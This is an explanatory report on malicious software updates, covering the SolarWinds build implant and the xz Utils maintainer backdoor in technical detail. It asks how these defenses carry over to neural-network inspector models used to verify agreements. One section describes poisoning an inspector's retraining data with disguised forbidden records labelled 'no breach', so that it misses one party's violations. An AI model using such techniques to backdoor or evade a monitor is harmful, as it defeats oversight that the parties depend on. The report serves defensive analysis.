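# Malicious software updates from trusted maintainers, and how far the defenses carry over to neural network inspectors

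## How software updates come to be trusted

A software update is a new version of a program, or of part of one, that replaces the version already on a user's machine. Updates repair faults and close security holes, and many machines install them automatically. Very few users read the code they install. They rely on the people who write it, the systems that package it and whoever approves the release, and an attacker who gains a place anywhere along that line can reach every user at once. In 2020 investigators discovered that attackers had done this to customers of the US software company SolarWinds by tampering with the system that assembled its product. In 2024 an engineer found a backdoor, meaning hidden behavior that an attacker can activate and that ordinary use does not reveal, in xz Utils, a compression tool common on Linux. One of the project's own maintainers had planted it. (A maintainer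 is a person with the right to change a project's official source code or publish its releases.)

Neural networks need updates too, and some proposals would use neural networks to check whether companies or governments keep their agreements. An attacker who corrupts an update to such a network can choose which violations it fails to detect.

### From a programmer's change to a user's machine

Suppose a popular library for reading image files crashes on certain photographs. A programmer changes four lines of its source code, the text in which people write programs, and submits the change to the project's repository, a shared store that keeps every earlier version. A second person reads the four lines, asks a question about one of them and accepts the change.

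A build turns source code into an artifact, the file that users normally install. An automated service usually runs the build, using a compiler and scripts. Whoever holds release authority, the power to decide what becomes the next official version, then declares the artifact to be, say, version 2.4.1. A signer attaches a digital signature, and the project uploads the file to a registry, a central store such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, describe how the file may then pass through public mirrors and company caches, and sometimes move on removable media into networks with no outside connection. Finally, an updater on the user's machine downloads the file, checks the signature and installs the new version.

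The image library almost certainly contains other people's work. A dependency is a package that a program needs in order to build or run, and dependencies have dependencies of their own. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) counted them for 500 popular projects, 50 from each of ten package collections. The average project in Maven, the main collection for Java, depended directly on 5.4 packages and indirectly on another 74.9. For npm the figures were 30.9 and 52.8, and for CocoaPods, which serves Apple's systems, only 0.5 and 0.7. In 28% of the Maven projects, there were more than ten indirect dependencies for every direct one. Each package has its own maintainers, build and releases, so a single update can depend on dozens of other updates from people the user has never heard of.

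### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, a file that differs by one character gives a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a hash. A user who has the right hash can therefore check a download of many gigabytes by comparing 64 characters. But the user may not have the right hash, because an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash printed next to it. Kalu and Davis point out that a bare checksum (a hash published for comparison) confirms a file's content but not its origin.

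Digital signatures let an updater check where a file came from. The signer generates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a file, the signer computes its hash and combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature. The updater computes the hash of the file it received, then tests that hash and the signature against the public key. The test succeeds only if someone used the private key to sign exactly that hash. The public key must also reach the user safely. It may come with the operating system, or in a certificate from an authority that has confirmed the signer's identity.

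In *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing*, a bulletin of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Cooper, Feldman and Witte (2018) write that a successful signature check shows that the code has not changed since it was signed and identifies who controlled it at that moment. It does not show that the code is harmless. The holder of the signing key may not have read the code, since many projects sign automatically when a build finishes, and the signed artifact may not even correspond to the published source.

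A correctly signed file can also be the wrong one to install. The Update Framework is a design that many update systems follow. *Security*, part of its documentation, describes a "rollback" attack, in which the attacker serves an older version with a known hole, and a "freeze" attack, in which the attacker keeps a machine from learning that a newer version exists. Every signature in these attacks can be genuine. A user also can't tell from a signature whether other users received the same file, so a dishonest keyholder could sign a special version for a single target.

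A provenance record is a signed statement of which source and build system produced an artifact. Users can compare it with what the project is supposed to use. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, grades how well these records are protected. Build Level 1 requires only that a record exist, and forging one is trivial. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key out of reach of the project's own build steps, which makes it hard for a project member to obtain a false record.

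Even a perfect provenance record shows only where a package came from. npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that provenance does not guarantee the absence of malicious code. Provenance gives developers a link to the source and the build instructions, but someone still has to audit them. Many packages also have no provenance record. In the document's sample output, all 1,267 packages in a project have valid registry signatures, but only 74 have verified attestations.

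### Four places to corrupt an update

An attacker can corrupt an update in the source code, in the build, in the distribution channel or at the release decision. A check at one of these points may not detect corruption at the others.

The source is corrupted when a malicious change enters the official code. SLSA gives the example of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, where a contractor with repository access submitted a change that redirected funds to themselves. After such a change, the build service can still correctly compile the code it receives, the provenance record can be true, and the signature can be valid.

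A build attack alters the built artifact but leaves the source code clean. The SolarWinds attackers put an implant on the build platform that added malicious behavior during each build. A reviewer could read every line in the repository and find nothing wrong, and a signer who signs whatever the build service produces will sign the altered file.

Signatures are most useful against attacks on the distribution channel, where the attacker swaps or alters the file after an honest build. For example, someone used leaked credentials to place a malicious file in the storage from which customers of the testing company Codecov downloaded directly. If users check signatures, an attacker without the signing key cannot make such a file pass. Rollback and freeze attacks remain possible, so The Update Framework has updaters refuse anything older than what they have already seen and let trust expire unless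 someone renews it.

The release decision is easy to overlook because abusing it doesn't require tampering with anyone's files. Whoever decides what becomes the next official version can publish a package built somewhere else. In the case of event-stream, a JavaScript package, the attacker controlled an innocuous dependency and published a malicious version of it without a matching change to the source. A person with release authority can also withhold a fix that users need. If the same person controls the signing key, the signature offers no protection, because it only confirms that this person approved the release.

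### Stolen rights and legitimate rights

How the attacker got access also matters. Someone who steals a password or a signing key is impersonating a maintainer, who may notice a release that nobody on the project made. The project can then revoke the key, and users can move to a clean version signed with a new one. Stronger logins and hardware that never lets a key leave the device make the theft harder.

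These measures do little against a maintainer who signs a malicious release with their own key, because there is no stolen login or key to detect. Cooper and colleagues therefore list the theft of a signing key and the signing of malicious code as separate threats. People with legitimate access rights made both the xz Utils backdoor and the change at SushiSwap.

The usual defense against a malicious maintainer is to require a second person to review each change. In November 2025, SLSA announced a version of its specification that added a Source Track, a set of requirements for how projects write, review and manage source code (SLSA, 2025). The track's highest level calls for two-party review, so a malicious contractor would need an accomplice or a careless colleague. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a working draft, describes ways around this requirement. One person may control two accounts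 and approve a change from the other, or an administrator may switch off the review rule, submit a change and switch the rule back on. Technical controls and audit records can deal with cases like these, but SLSA has no control for two trusted people who collude, a reviewer who approves without reading, or malicious code that looks innocent. For collusion, the draft suggests adding reviewers or using more senior ones, with diminishing returns.

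If the whole organization behind the software is malicious, users' only protections are its reputation, its legal exposure and, for open-source code, the chance that an outsider will read the code. The draft calls the choice of whom to trust "a judgement call with no straightforward answer". That may be tolerable for an image library, which people can replace, but it is less tolerable for a program that two parties who distrust each other have agreed to rely on.

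### When the update is a file of weights

A neural network's program code is mostly a fixed sequence of simple arithmetic. What the network does with an input depends on its weights, the numbers used in that arithmetic, which often run into the billions. A training program sets the weights by running the network on examples, measuring the error *L*, and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, *w* becomes *w* − η∇*L*(*w*), where ∇*L* gives the direction of steepest increase in the error and η sets the size of the step. After many repetitions, the program saves the weights in a file. Anyone who replaces that file changes the network's behavior without changing its code.

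An inspector model is a neural network that examines data or activity and reports only breaches of rules agreed beforehand. It would suit parties who want to check on each other without showing each other their files. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper, June 2026) proposes a system for verifying an AI agreement between rival states. The owner of a data center would feed randomly chosen records of the center's activity into an isolated set of computers. Software there, possibly including "inspector agents", would look for things like a forbidden use of an AI model, and only a minimal finding would leave the isolated computers.

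Other designs also limit the output. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor reads private data and answers true-or-false questions about it. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, describe parties who agree in advance on a model, a prompt and limits on what may go in and come out. To find out which of two people is richer, for example, the parties would allow only the answers "first" and "second". *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a way to run models in protected hardware that produces tamper-resistant evidence of the computation. This evidence can show which model ran, but not whether its answers can be trusted. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has already vetted the model for known vulnerabilities and backdoors. Someone has to repeat that vetting each time the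 model changes.

The model will also change. A conventional classifier, a network that sorts content into categories such as "breach" and "no breach", is not given the written rules. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains, it infers them from labeled examples, so a change of policy means retraining. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a quick way to do this, in which developers revise a set of rules in ordinary language, use it to produce new labeled examples, and train on those. Evasion also makes retraining necessary, even when the rules stay the same. Cankaya expects that a cheater could learn to get around any single method of analysis, and wants the verifier to be able to re-examine old records with newer software.

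OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard avoids part of this work because it reads the policy as text each time it judges something. The rules can therefore change without retraining the model, though an attacker could also alter the text. *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still perform better, and recommends considering one for more complex risks. A model that reads its rules would also need replacing once people found reliable ways to fool it, so retraining seems hard to avoid for any inspector that has to last.

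Whoever controls the retraining can therefore change what the inspector reports. For example, one party to an agreement could prepare the new training examples and include several hundred lightly disguised records of its own forbidden activity, labeled "no breach". If the training works, the new inspector will fail to report that activity but still report everyone else's. The written rules and the program code will be unchanged, and the new file will have a valid signature.

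Hashes and signatures work on a file of weights as they do on a program update, since they apply to any sequence of bytes. Kalu and Davis already count Hugging Face, a registry for machine-learning models, alongside npm and PyPI. Source review is harder to apply to weights. The image library's reviewer had four changed lines to read, whereas retraining may alter every number in a file of several billion. SLSA's draft describes a milder version of the problem, in which an attacker hides a malicious message in an image file and the reviewer sees only the changed bytes. The draft's remedy is to show the reviewer the image itself. Weights can't be displayed that way, so a reviewer has to examine the rules, the training examples and the training program instead. Approving those is of limited use unless someone independent can confirm that they, and nothing else, produced the file on offer. Even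 then, harmless-looking examples might have taught the network something that no reviewer noticed.

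## SolarWinds: a backdoor inserted during the build

Orion, the SolarWinds product that carried the backdoor, monitors the health of an organization's computer network. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that about 33,000 of the company's more than 300,000 customers had Orion, among them many US federal agencies and large corporations. In spring 2020 SolarWinds offered them an update, promising "bug fixes, increased stability and performance improvements", according to WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*.

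Investigators gave the name SUNBURST to the backdoor that reached customers inside the update. An implant they called SUNSPOT ran on SolarWinds' build machines and inserted the backdoor.

### From first access to shipped update

The estimated date of the first access moved earlier as evidence came in. In January 2021, SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dated the earliest suspicious activity found by then to September 2019. In May 2021, SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reported that the attackers had been inside its systems for at least nine months before October 2019, or since about January 2019.

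The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which later sued SolarWinds for misleading investors about its security, also dates the start of the intrusion to January 2019. According to its *Amended Complaint* (2024), the attackers logged in to the company's virtual private network, which provides remote access, using stolen credentials and a device the company did not manage. These are allegations, not court findings, but the complaint draws on internal emails and sworn testimony, and its date matches the company's own revised date.

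The SEC alleges that the attackers then collected passwords, moved from the corporate network to the software development systems, used accounts with administrator rights and disabled antivirus software. From about December 2019, they also copied some 7 million emails from more than 70 employees, including people in the security group.

The attackers ran tests before planting a backdoor, and no one at SolarWinds noticed. SolarWinds believes that modifications in an October 2019 release of Orion tested whether the attackers could insert code into a build. The SEC describes the test code as harmless and dates the test to November. The two dates may both be right, since TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019* reports that the test injections continued through November.

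The recovered copy of SUNSPOT was compiled on February 20, 2020, according to its timestamp. SolarWinds calls this copy an updated version, so the attackers presumably used an earlier tool for the trial. Over the following months they inserted SUNBURST into three Orion builds, and SolarWinds released the affected versions between March and June. The attackers removed their code from the build environment in June, but customers kept running the versions they had already installed.

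### How SUNSPOT worked

CrowdStrike, a security company that helped SolarWinds investigate, analyzed a copy of the implant. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes step by step how the implant worked.

A scheduled task started SUNSPOT whenever the build machine booted. The implant's filename imitated a Windows component, and its encrypted log imitated a file from VMware virtualization software. SUNSPOT first gave itself the privilege that debugging tools use to read other programs' memory. It then searched the running programs every second for MsBuild.exe, the Microsoft tool that compiled Orion. It had to check this often to change the source code before the compiler read it.

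SolarWinds makes dozens of other products, so the implant also had to recognize Orion. It read MsBuild's memory to find the command that had started the build, extracted the project's location from that command, and compared it with an encrypted name the attackers had stored in SUNSPOT. If the project was Orion, SUNSPOT prepared to replace one source file, InventoryManager.cs, with a backdoored version.

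Before the swap, SUNSPOT compared the hash of the file on disk with the value the attackers expected. If a SolarWinds programmer had edited the file in the meantime, the hashes would differ and SUNSPOT would not make the swap. Without this check, an outdated replacement might have conflicted with newer code elsewhere in Orion and made the build fail, and developers would have investigated. A second hash check confirmed that the replacement file had decrypted correctly.

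SUNSPOT saved a backup of the original source file, wrote the malicious version to a temporary file and moved that file into the original's place. The compiler then read it like any other source file. The attackers had surrounded their additions with instructions that switch off compiler warnings, so the added code triggered no warnings in the build log. When MsBuild finished, SUNSPOT restored the original and deleted the backup.

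The attackers had apparently also planned how to stop the implant. CrowdStrike found that SUNSPOT checked the machine for a particular named marker and, if it found one, completed any swap in progress before exiting. Killing it mid-swap could have left altered source code behind and caused build errors.

### Clean source and a valid signature

The malicious file never entered the repository. The build machine worked on its own copy of the source, and the file was in that copy only while a build ran. Requiring two people to approve every change would not have helped, because the attackers did not submit a change to the repository.

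KPMG's forensic team first searched two years of history in the source code system and found no sign of malicious changes, according to the firm's *Working together to mitigate the threat of future malware attacks*. The team then examined TeamCity, the system that coordinated the builds, and found nothing unusual. They found SUNSPOT only when they reached a machine that compiled the code. In TechTarget's *SolarWinds response team recounts early days of attack*, David Cowen of KPMG credits a developer who came across a powered-off virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one) with the compiled malicious code still on it.

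In December 2020, before anyone had announced the discovery of SUNSPOT, the security company ReversingLabs concluded that the attackers had directly modified Orion's source code, according to The Hacker News' *New Evidence Suggests SolarWinds* (2020). The attackers had modified the source that the compiler read, but not the source that the developers kept. The finished file would have looked much the same in either case, so outside analysts could not tell which had happened without access to SolarWinds' own machines.

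The signature was valid because the company's normal release process signed the file after the tampering, so the attackers did not need to steal the signing key. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) gives March 24, 2020 as the signing date of one affected file. SolarWinds has since begun running its builds in three separate environments, with separate credentials, and comparing the results.

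### What SUNBURST did on customers' machines

Orion loaded the infected file, a component called BusinessLayer, as a normal part of the program. FireEye found that SUNBURST then stayed inactive for a randomly chosen 12 to 14 days, so anyone who tested the update for a week before installing it widely would have seen no sign of it. After the delay, SUNBURST looked for security and analysis tools, disabling some and postponing its activity if it found others.

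Next it looked up the internet address of a name under avsvmcloud.com, a domain the attackers used. The name contained an identifier for the machine and an encoded form of the victim's internal network name, so the attackers could tell from the lookup who had installed the update. Their answer could shut the backdoor down for good or send it to a second server, through which they could list and write files, run programs, change settings or restart the machine. Traffic with this second server imitated that of the Orion Improvement Program, through which Orion already sent data to SolarWinds.

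In at least one case, the attackers used this access to install TEARDROP, a program that loads further malware directly into memory. They preferred to use stolen passwords where they could, and they routinely removed the backdoor once those passwords gave them reliable access. An organization could therefore have lost data even if a later search of its machines found no malicious files.

### How many victims

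The published figures measure different things. The largest, 18,000, is an upper limit on the number of customers who received the backdoor. SolarWinds based it on records of who had downloaded the affected versions. Some of those customers never installed them, and others installed them on servers with no internet connection, where SUNBURST could not contact the attackers.

The attackers went on to exploit far fewer customers. SolarWinds estimated from a sample of address-lookup data that fewer than 100 customers had servers that communicated with the attackers. The company had an interest in a low figure, but the SEC, which did not, also puts the number of secondary attacks at about 100, including those on companies and government agencies.

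The US government's count is slightly higher. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021), Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security advisor for cyber and emerging technology, said the hackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 private companies, and that investigators might find more. Krebs on Security (2021) lists the Commerce, Energy, Treasury and Justice departments and the Administrative Office of the US Courts among the places where TEARDROP was found.

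These totals may not cover the same victims. The US cybersecurity agency CISA's alert *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* describes incidents that matched the same adversary's behavior, even though investigators had found no compromised copy of Orion. The attackers also got in by other means, including abusing legitimate accounts, so a count of the whole campaign can exceed a count of those hacked through SUNBURST. Another official figure, "more than 16,000 computer systems" in the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2021), refers to systems that the attackers could spy on or disrupt, whether or not they did so.

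### Discovery, and two reports that came earlier

FireEye, a security company, found the backdoor while investigating a breach of its own network, in which intruders stole some of the tools it used to test clients' defenses. It traced the breach to Orion and told SolarWinds on December 12, 2020. TechTarget reports that the evidence was good enough for SolarWinds to confirm the problem quickly and identify three affected builds. FireEye published its findings the next day, about nine months after SolarWinds had signed the infected file.

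At least two customers had reported suspicious behavior before that. A US government agency installed Orion on trial in May 2020 and told SolarWinds in June that the software was contacting websites for no known purpose. According to the SEC, SolarWinds traced the contacts to BusinessLayer and saw that it was trying to send out information about the agency's network, but did not find the cause. The SEC's complaint does not name the agency but quotes testimony that refers to the Department of Justice. Techzine's *Department of Justice already knew of SolarWinds hack in May 2020*, which relays a *Wired* investigation, also says that the department noticed suspicious traffic in May.

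According to the SEC, a SolarWinds security executive considered two explanations: that an attacker was already inside the agency's network, or that attackers were studying Orion for use in larger attacks. The executive did not consider that SolarWinds itself had shipped the malicious code.

In October 2020 another customer, a cybersecurity company, reported that BusinessLayer had contacted a website and downloaded a malicious file. In internal messages, SolarWinds employees noted that this resembled the earlier case. The SEC alleges that when the customer asked on a call whether SolarWinds had seen Orion do this before, an employee said no, then wrote to a colleague, "Well I just lied." SolarWinds gave both incidents the lowest severity rating, 0 on a scale of 0 to 3. Its plan called for a rating of at least 2, and a report to the chief executive, when a compromise affected several customers.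 SolarWinds treated the second report as a problem at one customer, so it did not apply that rule.

SolarWinds gives a milder account, in which it describes two support cases that it believes, in hindsight, may be related to SUNBURST. It says it investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies. That investigation did not find the backdoor either. The conduct the SEC alleges in the second case is harder to excuse, because by then the company had two similar reports about the same component and could have compared them.

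### What the investigation left open

The recovered implant gives strong evidence of how the attackers altered Orion, but it does not identify them. The attackers had removed the language traces that often help investigators. CrowdStrike's analysis names no known group, and SolarWinds wrote in January 2021 that it had not independently verified who was responsible. That month the US government assessed only that the attack was "likely of Russian origin". In April, in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), it named Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, "with high confidence". Britain's cybersecurity agency judged SVR responsibility "highly likely", according to CyberScoop's *White House slaps sanctions on Russian cyber activities*. Russian officials had disputed earlier reports of Kremlin involvement, according to The Record's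 *White House formally blames Russian intelligence service SVR for SolarWinds hack*. The White House fact sheet gives the level of confidence but not the evidence behind it, so outsiders have to take the attribution partly on trust.

SolarWinds found that the attackers had created and moved files that it believes contained source code, but it could not determine what was in them. It found no SUNBURST in its more than 70 other products. It could not check other software companies, and its chief executive worried that similar tampering might be under way elsewhere, because many of them build their products in much the same way. The SolarWinds attack shows that this method can work, but the number of undetected attacks like it is unknown.

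How the attackers first got in remains unexplained. In May 2021 SolarWinds wrote that it did not know precisely when or how they did so, and it listed three likely routes: exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's product, guessing passwords, or deceiving an employee. The SEC dates a login by the attackers to January 2019, but they already had stolen credentials by then, so that login does not establish when or how the break-in began. TechTarget quotes the SEC as cautioning that they may have entered earlier "and through other means".

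## xz Utils: a backdoor planted by a maintainer

Whoever ran the online identity "Jia Tan" gained maintainer rights to xz Utils by working on the project for more than a year, whereas the SolarWinds attackers had to break in.

Lasse Collin and others designed the xz file format between 2005 and 2008, and Linux developers came to use it widely, including for the Linux kernel. Collin maintained xz Utils alone and without pay. Its compression code is in a library called liblzma, which other programs can load.

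### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by Google researcher Russ Cox, reconstructs the handover from public emails and repository records. According to Cox, Jia Tan sent a first patch to the project's mailing list on October 29, 2021, adding a small settings file for text editors. A second patch, a month later, fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds. More followed, and they look harmless to Cox even in retrospect.

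In April 2022 someone using the name Jigar Kumar began to complain that Collin was taking too long to accept Jia Tan's patches, although he had already accepted four. In May someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologized for being slow and wrote that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might take on a bigger role.

The complaints continued in June, when Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health issues and other things had limited what he could do, and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Ens expressed sympathy, then used the admission as a reason for Collin to hand over part of the work. On June 29 Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

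Kumar and Ens were probably invented to apply this pressure. Cox notes that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* adds that such accounts on Proton Mail had encryption keys created on the day of their first post or a few days earlier. Users can replace their keys, so the accounts may have been older than the keys.

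*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) examined 1,020 commits (recorded changes to the repository), 2,944 events on the code-hosting site GitHub and 307 mailing-list messages. In the months after Collin accepted Jia Tan's first commit, eight new people appeared on the mailing list, which had 29 active users. Six of them were active only in that period. The study found no direct link between Jia Tan and the other accounts that behaved this way.

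By September 2022 Jia Tan was telling the mailing list what the next release would contain. In November Collin changed the address for bug reports so that both he and Jia Tan received them. On December 30 Jia Tan merged a batch of changes directly into the repository, which required commit access. Cox dates Jia Tan's first release, version 5.4.2, to March 18, 2023, while Przymus and Durieux put the first release in December 2022.

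Collin had given a role to someone who had done a year of useful work, which is how volunteer projects usually find new maintainers. But Collin says in *xz backdoor*, his statement on the Tukaani project's website, that Jia Tan never had access to the main website or to the repositories on Collin's server.

### Test files and a release archive

Jia Tan split the backdoor into a payload (the malicious code) and a script that activated it. Only the payload was in the public repository.

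Compiled code in the repository would have looked suspicious, but a compression project needs odd and damaged compressed files for testing, and people cannot read such files as text. A note in the test directory, written long before Jia Tan arrived, explained that many of them were made by hand and had no better "source code" than themselves. On February 23, 2024, Jia Tan added files to this directory with the payload compressed and scrambled inside.

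In many Unix projects, the build runs a setup script that examines the machine before compiling. Maintainers usually generate this script and its helper files when they pack the source code into an archive for release, and leave them out of the repository. Jia Tan exploited this practice by putting a doctored copy of one helper file into the archive for version 5.6.0, published on February 24. When someone built xz from the archive, the helper extracted a hidden script from a test file, and that script added the payload to liblzma.

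Cox's *The xz attack shell script* (2024) describes the changes to the helper file as fairly plausible at a glance: a higher version number, a newer copyright year and a few cryptic lines. Anyone who built from the repository alone got a clean library, so an independent rebuild could test for differences between the archive and the repository. The extra file was not suspicious in itself, because legitimate archives contain many files that their repositories lack.

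The hidden script also continued only on Linux machines with a common type of processor and particular build tools, and only if the build was producing a Debian or RPM package, so an investigator who compiled the archive by hand would have seen nothing unusual.

The signature was valid too, because Jia Tan signed these archives with Jia Tan's own key. Persson pointed out on a Fedora mailing list that Fedora, a Linux distribution, had added that public key to its xz package in May 2023. (A distribution is a complete operating system that combines Linux with thousands of packages.) Fedora would therefore have accepted the key nine months before Jia Tan signed anything malicious with it.

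### From compression to remote login

The target was OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to most Linux servers remotely. OpenSSH itself does not use liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify its server program, sshd, to tell systemd, the software that starts and manages services, when sshd is ready. The modified sshd loads a systemd library, which at the time loaded liblzma, so the compression code was loaded into the login service.

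The payload took control there by using indirect functions, a feature that lets a library pick the fastest version of a routine for the processor it is running on. The code that makes this choice runs before the system locks the table a program uses to find its functions. The payload changed one entry in that table, so when sshd called a standard function for checking a login key, it ran the attacker's code instead.

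That code examined the key the visitor presented. According to Przymus and Durieux, someone with the attacker's private key could run commands before logging in or log in with any password. Nobody without that key could use the backdoor.

### Half a second

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by accident. He noticed that logins through sshd used a surprising amount of processor time on a computer running Debian's development version. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory.

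Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that a failed login attempt took 0.299 seconds with the clean library and 0.807 seconds with the infected one. The payload spent the extra time searching through function names in memory. When Freund started sshd by hand, the delay disappeared, because the payload stayed inactive unless it detected signs of an ordinary system start. He first suspected Debian's package, then found that the problem came from the xz project's own archive. He told Debian on March 28, 2024 and published his findings the next day.

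Others had already come close to finding the backdoor. On March 4, Red Hat's distributions began to show the Valgrind errors. Jia Tan committed a supposed fix on March 8, which Cox calls an effective misdirection. The next day, Jia Tan made the real fix by replacing the two test files that held the attack code. The stated reason was that a fixed random seed would let others reproduce the files. Version 5.6.1 came out the same day.

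On February 29, a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma, and the systemd project accepted the change on March 5. Once distributions adopted the change, the backdoor in liblzma would no longer have reached sshd through that library. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that the attacker knew the change was coming and hurried.

### Which systems received the backdoor

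New accounts again appeared to apply pressure, this time on the distributions. Jia Tan began writing to a Fedora developer in late February. A "Hans Jansen" asked Debian on March 25 to take version 5.6.1, and two more unknown accounts quickly supported the request. When a Debian contributor objected to an outsider making such a large update, one of these accounts replied that fixing the Valgrind errors mattered more than debating policy, in an exchange quoted in Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*. Debian took the new version on March 27. Jia Tan filed a request with Ubuntu on March 28, the day Freund alerted Debian.

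Debian had added the first backdoored version to its unstable branch on February 26 and to testing, the branch that becomes its next stable version, on March 5. Red Hat confirmed that the code had shipped in Fedora Rawhide, a development version, and in the Fedora 40 beta. Linux Compatible also lists security notices from Arch, Gentoo and Kali. Arch and Gentoo do not modify sshd to load the systemd library, so the backdoor lacked that route to the login service.

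Freund wrote that most distributions with the new versions had included them only in pre-releases. Fedora 40 probably came closest to shipping the backdoor in a finished release, since its beta already contained it. Przymus and Durieux argue that the attacker timed the work for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.4, released on April 30, and for an upcoming Debian release. The dates are consistent with that argument, but they do not show that either release was about to include the new xz.

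Przymus and Durieux know of no case of anyone using the backdoor. Debian returned to an older version of xz on March 28 and two days later stopped its build machines to reinstall them, apparently in case the malicious code had spread to them.

### The changes that prepared the ground

Only eight commits, all from 2024, contained malicious code. Przymus and Durieux therefore also examined Jia Tan's earlier activity, and found that several improvements to the project had increased Jia Tan's control or created something the backdoor later needed. The table combines their findings with Cox's timeline.

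| When | Change | Ordinary reason | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Translations, documentation, code review, answering users | Someone has to do it | A good reputation, with little scrutiny |
| Late 2022 | Move to GitHub | Better tools, less load on Collin's server | Control over the project's new home |
| March 2023 | New contact for OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service | Reports reach an active maintainer | Early sight of bug reports |
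| June 2023 | Support for indirect functions, from "Hans Jansen" | Slightly faster checksums | A way to run code early in a program's start |
| July 2023 | Indirect functions switched off in OSS-Fuzz builds | A conflict with a memory-checking tool | Less automated testing of that feature |
| January 2024 | Project website moved to GitHub | Easier editing | Control over the web page |

Most of the lines Jia Tan changed were documentation and translations, not program code. Przymus and Durieux suspect that automatic tools produced many of the translations, because there were so many languages. They also report that Jia Tan created the project's GitHub organization and so owned it, but in Cox's timeline Jia Tan joined an existing organization in October 2022. Either way, Jia Tan had broad rights in the organization, where much of the project's daily work now took place.

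It is uncertain whether the indirect functions were part of the plan. They gave a small speedup, and Collin reworked the patch himself before Jia Tan merged it. Jansen returned in 2024 to promote the backdoored version, which makes an innocent explanation hard to believe, but Przymus and Durieux leave the question open.

### Could anyone have recognized them?

After the attack, Collin reviewed Jia Tan's commits one by one. His review, published by Tukaani, marks most of them "OK" and describes ordinary faults such as a memory leak, a copying error and needlessly complicated code. In a few cases, Jia Tan kept insisting on something Collin disliked until Collin gave in. The earliest commit Collin identifies as preparation for the backdoor dates from January 2024, and he notes that it closely resembled code already in the project.

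The test files also gave little reason for suspicion. Collin explains that the project's test script automatically tries to decompress every matching file in the directory, so adding a file there makes it a test. This contradicts Freund's statement that no test used the files in version 5.6.0, which would have been a warning sign.

A reviewer had a better chance of catching a change from late February 2024. A stray full stop in a build file stopped a small test program from compiling, so xz was always built without support for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do. Someone who checked whether the finished xz used Landlock would have noticed the fault, but might have taken it for a typing mistake. Ormandy (2024) noted in a reply to Freund's report that the same account had also made an odd change to libarchive, another open-source project. Libarchive's developers reversed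 that change only after the xz discovery.

Participants at an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) concluded that reviewers can infer the intent of a commit only from its results, and that bugs and sabotage can look alike. The overall pattern was easier to see than the intent of any one commit, since bug reports, releases, the repository and the website all moved toward one person in little more than a year. But a genuine successor would have produced the same pattern, and Przymus and Durieux point out that a maintainer who treats every eager helper as a suspect will lose helpers. The pattern would not have justified an accusation, but it would have justified having a second person check the releases.

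Automated methods have so far flagged xz only after the backdoor was known. *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives xz the maximum score of 1.0 for how heavily important Debian packages depend on it, and only 0.21 for community popularity. Such scores can identify projects worth attacking, but not whether an attacker is already involved in one. As of August 2025, *Beneath the Mask* (2025) reported no known attempt to search other projects automatically for behavior like Jia Tan's.

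*Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether language models could detect the backdoor by comparing compiled libraries. The models summarized the differences between a clean version of liblzma and the backdoored 5.6.0, then used the summaries to judge whether the changes were malicious. GPT-5 classified them as malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini classified them as benign from its own summaries, but recognized the attack from GPT-5's. Because this is one famous case that may have been described in the models' training data, the result is little evidence of how often they would catch an unknown backdoor or raise a false alarm.

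It's also possible to block the method without judging anyone's intentions. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes isolating the phases of a build so that the compiling phase cannot read test files. That would have kept this payload out of liblzma. An attacker who knew of the rule would have to hide the payload among files the compiler needs, where reviewers look more closely.

### Projects that depend on one person

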